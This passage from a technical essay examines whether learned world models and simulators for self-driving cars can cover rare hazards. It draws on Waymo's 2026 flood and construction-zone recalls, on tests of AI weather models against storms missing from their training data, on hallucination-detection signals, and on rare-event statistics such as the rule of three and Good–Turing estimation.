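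None of these tests includes a version trained on the driving logs alone, so we can't tell how much the web video contributed in either rare or ordinary scenes. OmniDreams might have learned nearly everything it needed from 21,000 hours of driving, or its handling of snow and strollers might come mostly from Cosmos.

### How to check an elephant

Waymo's announcement gave no test results, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out. Results for its more exotic scenes would be hard to produce in any case. Researchers usually score generated lidar by its distance from a recording of the same moment. In one common form, the Chamfer distance between a generated set of points P and a recorded set Q is

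d(P, Q) = mean over p in P of min‖p − q‖² + mean over q in Q of min‖q − p‖²

The first term takes each generated point and finds the nearest recorded one, which penalises objects the model invented. The second does the reverse and penalises objects it left out. *GEM: Generating LiDAR World Model via Deformable Mamba* (2026), whose model is unrelated to the GEM video model, reports a distance of 0.38 for predictions one second ahead on nuScenes and 0.67 for three seconds. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) also tests its lidar model mainly on recorded drives, from Waymo's public dataset. The score can't be calculated for an elephant on a city street, because there are no recorded points Q to compare with the generated ones.

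Waymo could still test whether knowledge carries over from video to lidar. It could remove every recording of an animal its cars do meet, such as horses, from the post-training data. It could then give the model only the camera images from one of those recordings and compare the lidar it generates with what the sensor measured. A close match would make the generated elephant more credible. Engineers could also park a sensor car beside an elephant enclosure at a zoo. That would check the animal's shape and how its skin reflects laser light, but not how it would react to an approaching car.

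Outside tests are far from settling the question. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) tested how stable Genie 3's scenes remained over long runs when steered with keyboard commands. It did not test Waymo's driving version or its handling of hazards. Google DeepMind introduced a successor, Genie 4, in October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can drift over time. In a driving simulator, an obstacle that drifts by a metre could turn a collision into a near miss.

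Some developers don't think visual quality is the right goal for a world model. Wang Liang of Baidu, which runs driverless taxis, wants one to be an "examiner" and not a "video-generating painter", according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). But a model used to test driving software has to classify failures correctly, and Baidu still relies heavily on road testing for that. Each new version of Baidu's software drives more than 700,000 km on roads with a human safety operator before it carries passengers.

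### Tornadoes and traffic cones

Web video contains more rare events than any fleet's logs, but people choose what to film and post. The number of clips of a hazard depends on how often people meet it and how likely they are to upload it:

clips = encounters × P(upload | encounter)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion drives include 100 encounters with a tornado and a million with a confusing row of traffic cones. If half of the people who encounter a tornado post a video, and one in a million of those who encounter the cones does, the web gains 50 tornado clips and one cone clip, even though the cones are 10,000 times more common.

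There is little direct evidence for such a bias, because nobody has published a count of the hazards in Genie 3's training video, but indirect evidence suggests it exists. *Cosmos 3* had too few rare driving scenes despite drawing on billions of source videos, and the OmniDreams team searched its own driving logs for more construction zones. The team didn't compare its logs with web video, but its choice makes sense if hazards that few people would bother to film are easier to find in logs.

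Not all web footage is so selective. The YouTube collection used to train Vista consists largely of long, uneventful drives, which probably include plenty of cones. But those drives rarely show a driver passing on the wrong side of the cones and meeting a road crew, so for events like that, web video has the same survivorship bias as a fleet log.

An excess of tornado clips in the training data does no harm if an engineer only wants a model that can generate a tornado. It becomes a problem when the number of clips influences which hazards engineers think they have covered. A simulator that generates a convincing tornado may seem ready for other hazards, even if it has learned little about a badly marked lane closure.

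### Floods and closed lanes

In April 2026, two months after Waymo published its simulated flood, one of its empty cars encountered a real flood on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, and nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

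Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. It did not explain what caused this behaviour. Because Waymo owns the cars, it could act on the day of the accident, using weather rules and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In May it was still working on a permanent fix.

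The next recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. Waymo called this "an area of improvement" in a public statement reported in ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

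The software update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, rank those zones above other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned works and gave its remote staff more ability to help. It began to return to freeways on 25 June. By October, cars were entering closed lanes again:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
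|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving, then made operational changes |
| 20 April | An empty car drove into flood water in San Antonio | Kept cars off faster roads at times and places with a high flood risk |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
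| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents involved closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Withdrew from freeways in every market |

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reported that the 6 November update was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The last incidents in the table happened three days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions.

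Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other recall that day was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed.

### Was the simulator at fault?

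The flood recall shows most clearly that a model's ability to depict a hazard doesn't ensure that a car will handle it. Waymo's model could depict a flooded street in February, yet in April a Waymo car recognised flood water and drove into it. To prevent that, someone would have had to simulate a flood on a fast road, and the simulation would have had to show the car losing control. Engineers would then have had to notice the problem and make a correction that worked outside the simulator. Flood video helps only with the first of these steps. The February example also posed a different problem, because it showed a residential cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, where a car clearly shouldn't drive at 40 mph.

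However, the recalls don't show that the simulator was wrong, and the filings don't mention simulation. Waymo may never have simulated a flood on a faster road, or it may have run one whose outcome was too mild. Its engineers may even have seen the failure in simulation and not yet released a fix. The world model also became public only in February, and it is unclear how much it had contributed to the software on the road in April.

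Recalls also show only the faults that weren't caught before deployment. Waymo has 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, by its own figures, which Rivers cites, and simulation may well have helped it remove other faults before anyone encountered them. A fair test would compare the cars' failure rates in simulated and real closures, but Waymo has not published those numbers.

The hazards were ordinary ones, road closures and standing water. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why world models get stuck at roadworks, argues that both must have been in the training system already. It suggests that familiar elements can combine with the car's speed, the surrounding traffic and temporary signs to cause a new failure. It also warns against blaming the world model, because a car can end up in a closed lane either by missing a sign or by ranking the dangers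 wrongly.

If five features of a road closure, such as the spacing of the cones and the speed of nearby traffic, can each take ten values, there are 100,000 possible versions. This favours general video models, which can generate many combinations that no camera has recorded. But someone still has to choose which ones to test, and a model's ability to generate all 100,000 doesn't show which will cause the car to make a mistake.

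The autumn incidents also weaken the case for fleet data. By June, Waymo had its own cars' sensor recordings of at least 13 construction-zone failures, along with the commands that led to them, and it is hard to imagine more relevant deployment data. Its cars still entered closed lanes 11 more times in October and November. The failure rate may have fallen, since the fleet had grown and Waymo hasn't said how many closures its cars passed correctly. But even after the fleet had met the hazard repeatedly and Waymo had specifically tried to fix the problem, failures were still common enough that Waymo took its cars off the freeway.

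## What happens when a learned simulator leaves its data, and can it tell?

Waymo found out about its closed-lane failures when its cars drove into closed lanes. A simulator that warned engineers whenever it left the range of its training data would let them find such gaps earlier. It is hard to test whether driving simulators can do this, because few outsiders know which hazards a large video model was trained on. The test is cleaner in weather forecasting, where AI models are learned simulators trained on decades of observation-based records. Researchers can delete the most violent storms from those records, train a model on the rest, and compare its forecasts with storms that really happened.

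### Hurricanes without the strongest storms

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting centre ECMWF makes by fitting a physics-based model to observations. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used ERA5 to train FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back in produces a longer forecast. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

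The team created gray swans by removing every training sample in which the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this cut-off removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the data, so the team made a comparison set of the same size that kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

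One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in one day in 2023. Networks trained on strong storms forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa, the team's threshold for Category 5. The five networks trained without strong storms, each run from 51 slightly different versions of the initial weather, all forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster who relied on them would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

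The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed the 988 hPa cut-off, the predicted storm strengthened with the real one at first, then more slowly near the cut-off. When it began after the crossing, the network predicted that the storm would weaken towards intensities found in the training data. This is a softened outcome, in which the forecast track is about as accurate as with the full data but most of the storm's strength is missing. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because all the networks did equally well on global weather and on weaker cyclones.

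Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from only one ocean basin at a time. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that the test storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on everything. Strong Atlantic storms were even scarcer in training, and removing them gave a similar result. Examples from other basins evidently helped, but storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, which had stayed in the training data throughout, didn't. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water, so the two kinds differ in how wind relates to pressure.

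Something similar seems to have happened with the 2024 Dubai rainfall. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that AI models forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. The training data probably included comparable storms from other regions.

An engineer might hope to catch a bad forecast by checking its physics. In a real cyclone, the pull of the low pressure at the centre roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

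g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

Here Z is the height of a constant-pressure surface, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the circling wind, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. Even the good forecasts failed the check, so it could not have distinguished them from the bad ones.

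### Record heat and a dispute about averages

Withholding storms is an artificial test, but plenty of real weather records are now being broken. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave counts many times because it covers many grid cells.

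The AI models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, across all weather, but HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if forecasts were capped near the old maximum. They also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between two AI models would have been weak evidence that a forecast was right.

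Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, that the comparison mixed two kinds of forecast. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which is best done by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow will be either 36 °C or 42 °C with equal probability, and the record is 40 °C. The forecast that minimises squared error is 39 °C, which breaks no record, although the model may have learned that a record is as likely as not. HRES calculates one possible future without averaging, so it will sometimes forecast 42 °C.

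Wessel and colleagues therefore tested AI models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures. They compared two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble that they had statistically corrected using its forecasts and errors from 2018 and 2019. The first column of numbers is the share of heat records that were hotter than every member of the ensemble. The second is the number of records that occurred divided by the number the ensemble predicted, so 1 is ideal and a higher value means the ensemble predicted too few.

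| Ensemble | Records above every member (%) | Observed records ÷ predicted records |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45 | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 9–16 | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21 | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17 | about 0.97 |

The AI ensembles missed far fewer records and predicted close to the right number. The corrected physics ensemble resembles a simulator that engineers have calibrated against deployment data. The correction eliminated most of the missed records, but the ensemble then predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, because the bell curve used in the correction fits record heat poorly.

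The size of the AI models' advantage depends on which dataset they are scored against. The main comparison used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 record cases. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Scored against ERA5, the AI models did better on some measures and worse on others. At 5,778 weather stations they were ahead, though less clearly than in the main comparison. There, 50 to 52 per cent of station records exceeded every AI ensemble member, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble.

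The reply doesn't overturn the hurricane result. A July record in London would be an ordinary summer day in southern Spain, so training data from the whole globe already includes such heat. Wessel and colleagues accept that limits on extrapolation may remain, and their study covers only one year and one kind of extreme. Physics World reports that the team behind the original comparison is now testing ensemble models too.

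Newer models have become better at forecasting where cyclones will be, but not how strong their winds will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 gave better location forecasts than the physics ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated the strength of those winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average.

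Both AI models were trained on ERA5, which is known to understate cyclone winds, and then fine-tuned on ECMWF's sharper operational analysis. Their storms were still closer in strength to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues don't claim that pretraining caused this, but the result would fit with fine-tuning having only partly corrected the bias learned from ERA5. A developer who fine-tunes a web-trained video model on fleet logs should check whether biases from the web video remain.

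In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) create storms missing from the record by searching for small changes to a real storm's initial weather that would make it worse. From Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, they made a storm that turns west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, but the storms' value would depend on whether the weather model used in the search is right about conditions nobody has observed.

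The other approach splits the work between a learned model and separate software. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes forecasts of the July 2023 floods in northern China in which an AI model supplied the large-scale weather and a regional physics model calculated the rain. Forecasts of rainfall above 400 mm were useful up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a conventional global model supplied the large-scale weather. Some driving simulators similarly leave motion and collisions to separate software.

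### New combinations and new extremes

An older paper, *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024), found a similar boundary in video generators trained on simple animations of moving and colliding shapes that followed the laws of mechanics exactly. The generators predicted motion almost perfectly within the range of the training examples. They got better at predicting new combinations of familiar objects as the training set covered more combinations. They failed when speeds or sizes were outside the training range, and neither larger models nor more data of the same kind fixed this. The generators seemed to copy the closest training example instead of applying a general rule, and colour mattered more than speed in determining which example was closest.

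Generators have become much better in the two years since, but the distinction between new combinations and extrapolation has held up well. FourCastNet did reasonably well at forecasting a strong cyclone in a basin that had none in the training data, which is a new combination of familiar things. When a cyclone was stronger than any in training, the model had to extrapolate, and its forecasts stayed close to the training data. In driving, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a tree-hauling truck in snow is probably a new combination, which general video may cover. A collision at twice the speed of any in the training data is an extrapolation, and perhaps any collision is for a model trained only on near misses.

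That last case is worrying, because a fleet log with many near misses but no crashes looks a lot like a weather record without the strong storms. If the hurricane result carries over to driving, the model won't learn what an impact does from more near misses, but it might learn from crashes filmed in another country, since cars collide in the same way everywhere. Footage that only looks like a crash may help as little as the storms outside the tropics did.

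The comparison between weather and driving has limits. Drivers can brake to avoid a crash, but nobody can prevent a hurricane, so weather records include the strong storms that occur and don't have the survivorship bias of driving logs. Forecasters also don't control the atmosphere, so the weather experiments can't show whether a model responds correctly to an unusual action, which is the main thing a driving simulator has to do. And the web video used to pretrain video models usually includes some crashes, whereas FourCastNet's training data had no strong tropical cyclones after the deletion. The weather test is in that sense harsher than real life, although Vista and GEM softened most crashes anyway.

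Weather services can also fall back on a dependable physics model. Engineers can use physics to calculate how far a car will slide on a wet road, but not to predict whether the person behind the van is about to step out.

### Three warning signals

FourCastNet gave no sign that it had gone beyond its training data. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that world models often do give signs that the right checks can detect. They define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and they attribute it mainly to poor data coverage.

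To test this, the researchers built MMBench2, which contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and Atari games. Every recording includes the actions that produced it. Expert programs supplied many of the runs. The researchers added runs with random actions, runs by people playing at a keyboard, and expert runs with some actions reversed, weakened or dropped, so the data would include mistakes and recoveries. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other 10 for later.

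The model works in stages, and each can fail differently. First, an encoder compresses the picture. Given a maze it has never seen, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but replace the walls with those of a maze from its training data. The model's later predictions all take place in the wrong maze. Hansen and Wang call this perceptual hallucination.

A second network predicts the next compressed picture from the current one and the action. Where its training data contains too few different actions, the network may ignore the action, which is the fault described in *Does the Action Matter?*. The researchers test for this by shuffling actions between examples. If the prediction error grows by less than 10 per cent, the network is ignoring the actions.

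The remaining fault appears over many steps, when the predicted scene becomes impossible. In Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

For each fault there is a signal that needs no labels and no extra training. The round-trip residual takes the model's predicted next state ẑ, turns it into a picture, compresses that picture again, and measures how much has changed:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

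A picture unlike anything the encoder knows tends to come back altered. Flow instability uses the fact that the model removes noise in several steps and has a guess x̂ at the clean result after each one. It averages how far the guess moves during the later steps:

u_f = mean of ‖x̂(k+1) − x̂(k)‖ over the second half of the steps

If the scene and action give the model enough to go on, the guess should have settled by then. The third signal is inter-seed variance. The program repeats the prediction from the same scene and action with different random noise, and measures how much the N results differ:

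u_s = variance of ẑ₁, ẑ₂, …, ẑ_N

All three rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by m, the typical change from one step to the next.

The researchers compared the signals with actual errors in about 9,000 held-out clips of 24 frames. They scored each prediction by how much closer it came to the real video than a still copy of the last known frame did. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with this score, where −1 would mean that a higher signal always went with a worse prediction.

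That is a strong correlation, though some of it may come from the way the quantities are built. In a nearly still scene, m is small, which raises the signal, and a still frame is hard to beat, which lowers the measure of success, so lack of motion alone would push the two in opposite directions. A separate test supports this suspicion. It uses AUROC, the chance that a faulty case gets a higher warning than a sound one, where guessing scores 0.5. For predictions that broke away from the real scene, the three signals scored 0.919 to 0.939, and motion alone scored 0.927. For ignored actions, the signals did better than motion, scoring 0.868 to 0.887 against 0.803.

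### Rebalanced training and 50 new runs

If poor coverage causes the errors, changing the mix of training data should reduce them. Each of the 200 tasks had 260 runs, but a run could last 25 frames or 1,000, so ordinary sampling by frame drew some tasks 40 times as often as others. Hansen and Wang continued training but sampled every task equally. Multi-step prediction accuracy rose by 0.88 decibels, equivalent to about 18 per cent less squared error, and all three warning signals fell. The model also became more sensitive to actions. The published comparison doesn't include a model that received the same extra training with the old sampling, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the new mix.

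This improvement is easy to make, and it should help with hazards that appear only a few times in a log, such as the construction zones that OmniDreams gave extra weight. It can't help with events missing from the log, as Sun and colleagues point out for gray swans.

Hansen and Wang collected new data to cover situations missing from the training data. Their program simulated several courses of action in the world model, chose the one with the highest warning signal, and carried it out in the real task. They collected 50 of these runs per task and fine-tuned the model on them, then used it to plan actions in the 10 tasks it had never trained on. They repeated the process with data from other sources. The best possible score is 1, and acting at random scored 0.118.

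| Data for fine-tuning, 50 runs per task from each source | Score on the new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No actions at all | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with the highest warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert program | 0.362 |
| Human players | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 0.390 |

Fine-tuning on fifty runs came most of the way to matching the result from human players' data. The gain from 0.276 to 0.325 is uncertain because each score comes from only three attempts per task, but the predictions clearly improved, from far worse than a frozen picture before fine-tuning to better than one afterwards. Fine-tuning on idle or random actions in the right environment left the model worse at planning than no fine-tuning at all. Uneventful fleet miles could conceivably make a driving model worse at handling emergencies in the same way.

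The study also includes a small comparison between general and specialised training. Hansen and Wang used the encoder from Wan 2.1, a general video generator, to compress and restore pictures from the new tasks. It restored them far more accurately than their own encoder, at 36.6 decibels against 17.1. After fine-tuning on the new tasks, their own encoder overtook it, reaching 38.0. Broad training was therefore more useful in an unfamiliar scene until the specialised encoder had a little data from that scene. But the comparison tests only how well an encoder reproduces a picture it has been given, which is much easier than predicting what happens next.

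A developer may be able to use the warning signals to find the gaps in a world model and then fill them with a few dozen recordings, but only if it can return to the situations the model predicts badly. The 50 "real" runs came from live simulators, where a robot that falls over starts again a moment later. On a public road, a car that followed this method would carry out the manoeuvre whose result it was least able to predict. Staged trials with dummies, like the Wisconsin team's, can supply some of the recordings at low speed, but not recordings of a fatal freeway crash. Hansen and Wang also say it is an open question whether their results apply to models with billions of parameters or to recordings from real robots.

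### Would a harmless ending set off the alarm?

All three signals respond to trouble inside the model, but a softened outcome may cause none. For example, in the model's version, the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van may halt just in time. A woman standing at the kerb is an ordinary image, so it should survive the round trip through the encoder. If the model has seen thousands of such encounters end safely, its guess may settle quickly. Different random seeds may also all produce the same safe ending. If the model gives a crash a probability of one in a thousand when the true figure is eight in ten, an engineer who generates eight futures has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no crash, and the low variance will make the model look confident.

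However, the signals depend on the action as well as the scene. A car holding its speed towards a pedestrian is rare in any log, even if the scene is common, and that rarity could show up as instability. The signals were also fairly good at identifying ignored actions, such as when a simulated car stops despite a command to keep going.

The hurricane experiment gives reason for doubt, though. Its five networks and 51 starting conditions vary more than a single model with different random seeds, yet the forecasts still agreed that Hurricane Lee would weaken. Sun and colleagues wrote that the forecasts gave "no signal" of being inaccurate. The experiment doesn't test flow instability, because FourCastNet doesn't remove noise in steps, but it shows that a model can be consistently wrong about an extreme absent from its training data.

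A different kind of detector learns what real transitions look like and then checks predictions against them. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, trained one for a world model that they left unchanged. They took pairs of consecutive states from real recordings, added noise to the second state, and trained a small network to point back towards the clean version. For a predicted state ẑ that follows state z, the network's output s(ẑ | z) is like an arrow towards the nearest state that could really follow. The detector uses its squared length:

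D = ‖s(ẑ | z)‖²

A long arrow means the prediction is far from anything reachable, as when a wall dissolves or an object appears from nowhere. The network gives a separate arrow for each patch of the image, so the arrows also show where the error is. Moving the prediction a short way along the arrows corrects it.

The detector's AUROC was 0.80 in one simple navigation environment and 0.69 in another. The task was fairly artificial, because the team labelled the worse half of all predictions hallucinated and the better half correct. The detector needed no labelled errors for training, which matters for rare events because labels for them are scarce. Correcting a single step improved nearly every prediction but reduced the error by only 6.4 per cent in one environment and 3 per cent in the other.

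MEND checks for impossible states, so it would miss a wrong prediction that a pedestrian stops at the kerb, because that is possible. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that no corrector can distinguish a valid alternative future from the true one, and their method assumes that errors produce invalid states. They also tried a detector for predictions that are possible but don't fit the action, which would include a car braking when the action is to drive on. It scored 0.49, no better than guessing. They expect it to do better where the same scene can lead to several outcomes, as in traffic, but have not yet tested that.

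Training such a detector on fleet logs might even do harm. The detector would learn that cars slow down near pedestrians and that vehicles don't touch. A correct prediction of a crash would then look abnormal, and the correction would pull it towards the nearest familiar, safe outcome. Including crashes in the detector's training data would fix this, but a developer who had enough of them could also use them to train the world model.

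Neither Hansen and Wang nor Alrasheed and colleagues tested their warning signals on softened hazards. A first test could use recordings that Xu and colleagues already have of failed robot runs for which a world model mostly predicted success. If the signals were no higher for those false successes than for correctly predicted successes, they would be of little use against the fault that matters most here.

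## How much of the tail can recorded data cover?

A working warning signal would identify which situations engineers should record, but they would still have to wait for those situations to happen on public roads. Simple arithmetic gives the length of that wait, which is the same whichever model learns from the recordings.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that a fleet drives n miles and a certain event never happens. If the event has the same small chance p in every mile, and one mile doesn't affect the next, the chance of such a clean record is

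(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a hazard has probability p of occurring in any given mile, the chance that a fleet drives n miles without encountering it is about e^(−np). Statisticians usually set the cutoff at 0.05, which e^(−np) reaches when np is about 3. After n miles without the hazard, they can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

For 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's total in early 2026, the limit is 1.5 events per 100 million miles. The US road death rate was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025 (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026) and 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). A fleet could drive 200 million miles without a death and still not have shown that it was safer than the national average. To show that at the 2026 rate, it would need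 about 294 million miles without a death, or 465 million with one. Showing that it was ten times safer would take nearly 3 billion miles without a death.

Even that comparison is rough, because the national figure includes motorcycles, country roads and drunk drivers. A new software version may also have a different p, so miles driven with the old version count only if the two behave alike. After only 200 km without an intervention, the length of World Engine's road test, the true rate could still be 1.5 interventions per 100 km.

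By the same rule, a hazard absent from 200 million miles of a fleet's logs could still occur 1.5 times per 100 million miles, or 45,000 times a year over the 3 trillion miles Americans drive. No one can tell from the logs alone whether it happens at all.

### Ten thousand kinds of hazard

Each of these hazards may contribute little to the total risk, but there are many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds, such as a sofa sliding off a trailer or a horse on a slip road, and that each occurs once per billion miles. In 200 million miles, a fleet would encounter, on average, about 2,000 such events. The chance of never encountering a particular kind is e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent, so about 8,200 kinds would remain unseen. Together, these unseen kinds would still occur about 8.2 times per million miles.

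| Miles driven | Hazards met | Kinds never met | Kinds met exactly once | Future encounters with unmet kinds, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 2,000 | 8,187 | 1,637 | 8.19 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 3,679 | 3,679 | 3.68 |
| 2 billion | 20,000 | 1,353 | 2,707 | 1.35 |
| 5 billion | 50,000 | 67 | 337 | 0.07 |

After 5 billion miles, the fleet has met nearly every kind of hazard, but only because all kinds are equally rare in this example. If half of the kinds occurred once per 10 billion miles instead, about 3,000 of them would still be missing from its data.

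Engineers don't know how many kinds of hazard exist, so they can't work out the last column this way. They can estimate it with a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of kinds that the fleet has met exactly once, then

rate of unseen kinds ≈ f₁ / n

In the example, dividing 1,637 by 200 million miles gives the correct answer, 8.2 per million miles, without using the figure of 10,000 kinds.

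To see why it works, take a hazard with rate pᵢ. The chance of meeting it exactly once in n miles is n·pᵢ·e^(−n·pᵢ). Adding this up over all hazards and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ · e^(−n·pᵢ)

which is each hazard's rate multiplied by the chance that the fleet hasn't met it yet. The hazards don't have to be equally common for this to hold.

The more obvious method is to set each hazard's frequency to its share of the recorded events. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, this leaves no probability for anything not yet observed. A simulator calibrated this way to the fleet in the example would give 8,187 of the 10,000 hazards a frequency of zero.

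One recording of a hazard is seldom enough to learn from, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to situations with fewer than some minimum number of examples. In the fleet example, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 hazards has five recordings is only about 2 per cent. In data from wearable motion sensors, Pal and colleagues found that about 95 per cent of what a device would encounter fell into situations with fewer than five examples, and the figure was about the same for 275 hospital admissions.

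Both figures depend heavily on how finely the team divided the data. For example, one set of motion recordings contained 14 kinds of activity, but 78 kinds of situation once the team also distinguished the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. With only 275 admissions sorted by diagnosis code, most codes are unlikely to have come up five times.

### When hazards cluster or share a cause

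Engineers have to define the kinds of hazard before they can count them. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes a common approach, in which software tags recordings with activities such as braking or changing lanes. Engineers then search for a combination of tags and count how many times it occurs per hour.

Comparing recorded data with a list of hazards written in advance shows which hazards the data lacks. For example, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) lists possible changes from one hazardous state to another at an intersection. Seven of them never occurred in its dataset, and another four occurred only one to four times. But such a list contains only the hazards that somebody thought of.

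The tail can be much easier to cover when hazards share causes. If the 10,000 hazards in the example are variations on 100 causes, such as an object falling from a vehicle ahead, each cause occurs once per 10 million miles. The fleet would then meet each cause about 20 times in 200 million miles, and would almost certainly meet all 100. This helps only if the model learns the cause instead of memorising each variation. As in the weather experiments, the model is more likely to do this for new combinations than for new extremes.

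Clustering, by contrast, can make the Good–Turing estimate too low. Suppose each storm or badly marked road closure affects five of the fleet's cars. The expected number of recordings is still 2,000, but they come from only 400 events, and about 9,600 kinds of hazard stay unseen instead of 8,187. No kind is recorded exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although unseen kinds will produce 9.6 recordings per million miles. Counting events instead of cars corrects this error. On one day in May, seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. An engineer would have to decide how many independent encounters that was before using the formula.

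Both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate also assume that future driving resembles past driving. A fleet that expands from Phoenix to a city with icy winters has no record of driving on ice, so its Phoenix data can't support either estimate for icy roads.

### Simulated crashes still need real frequencies

Simulation looks like a way around the wait, since a computer can drive a billion miles without leaving the building. But a simulator that reproduces traffic faithfully also reproduces how uneventful it is. Importance sampling avoids most of the wasted computing. The simulator makes dangerous events common, and engineers then count each simulated crash as a small fraction of a crash:

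P(crash) ≈ (1/N) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · c(xᵢ)

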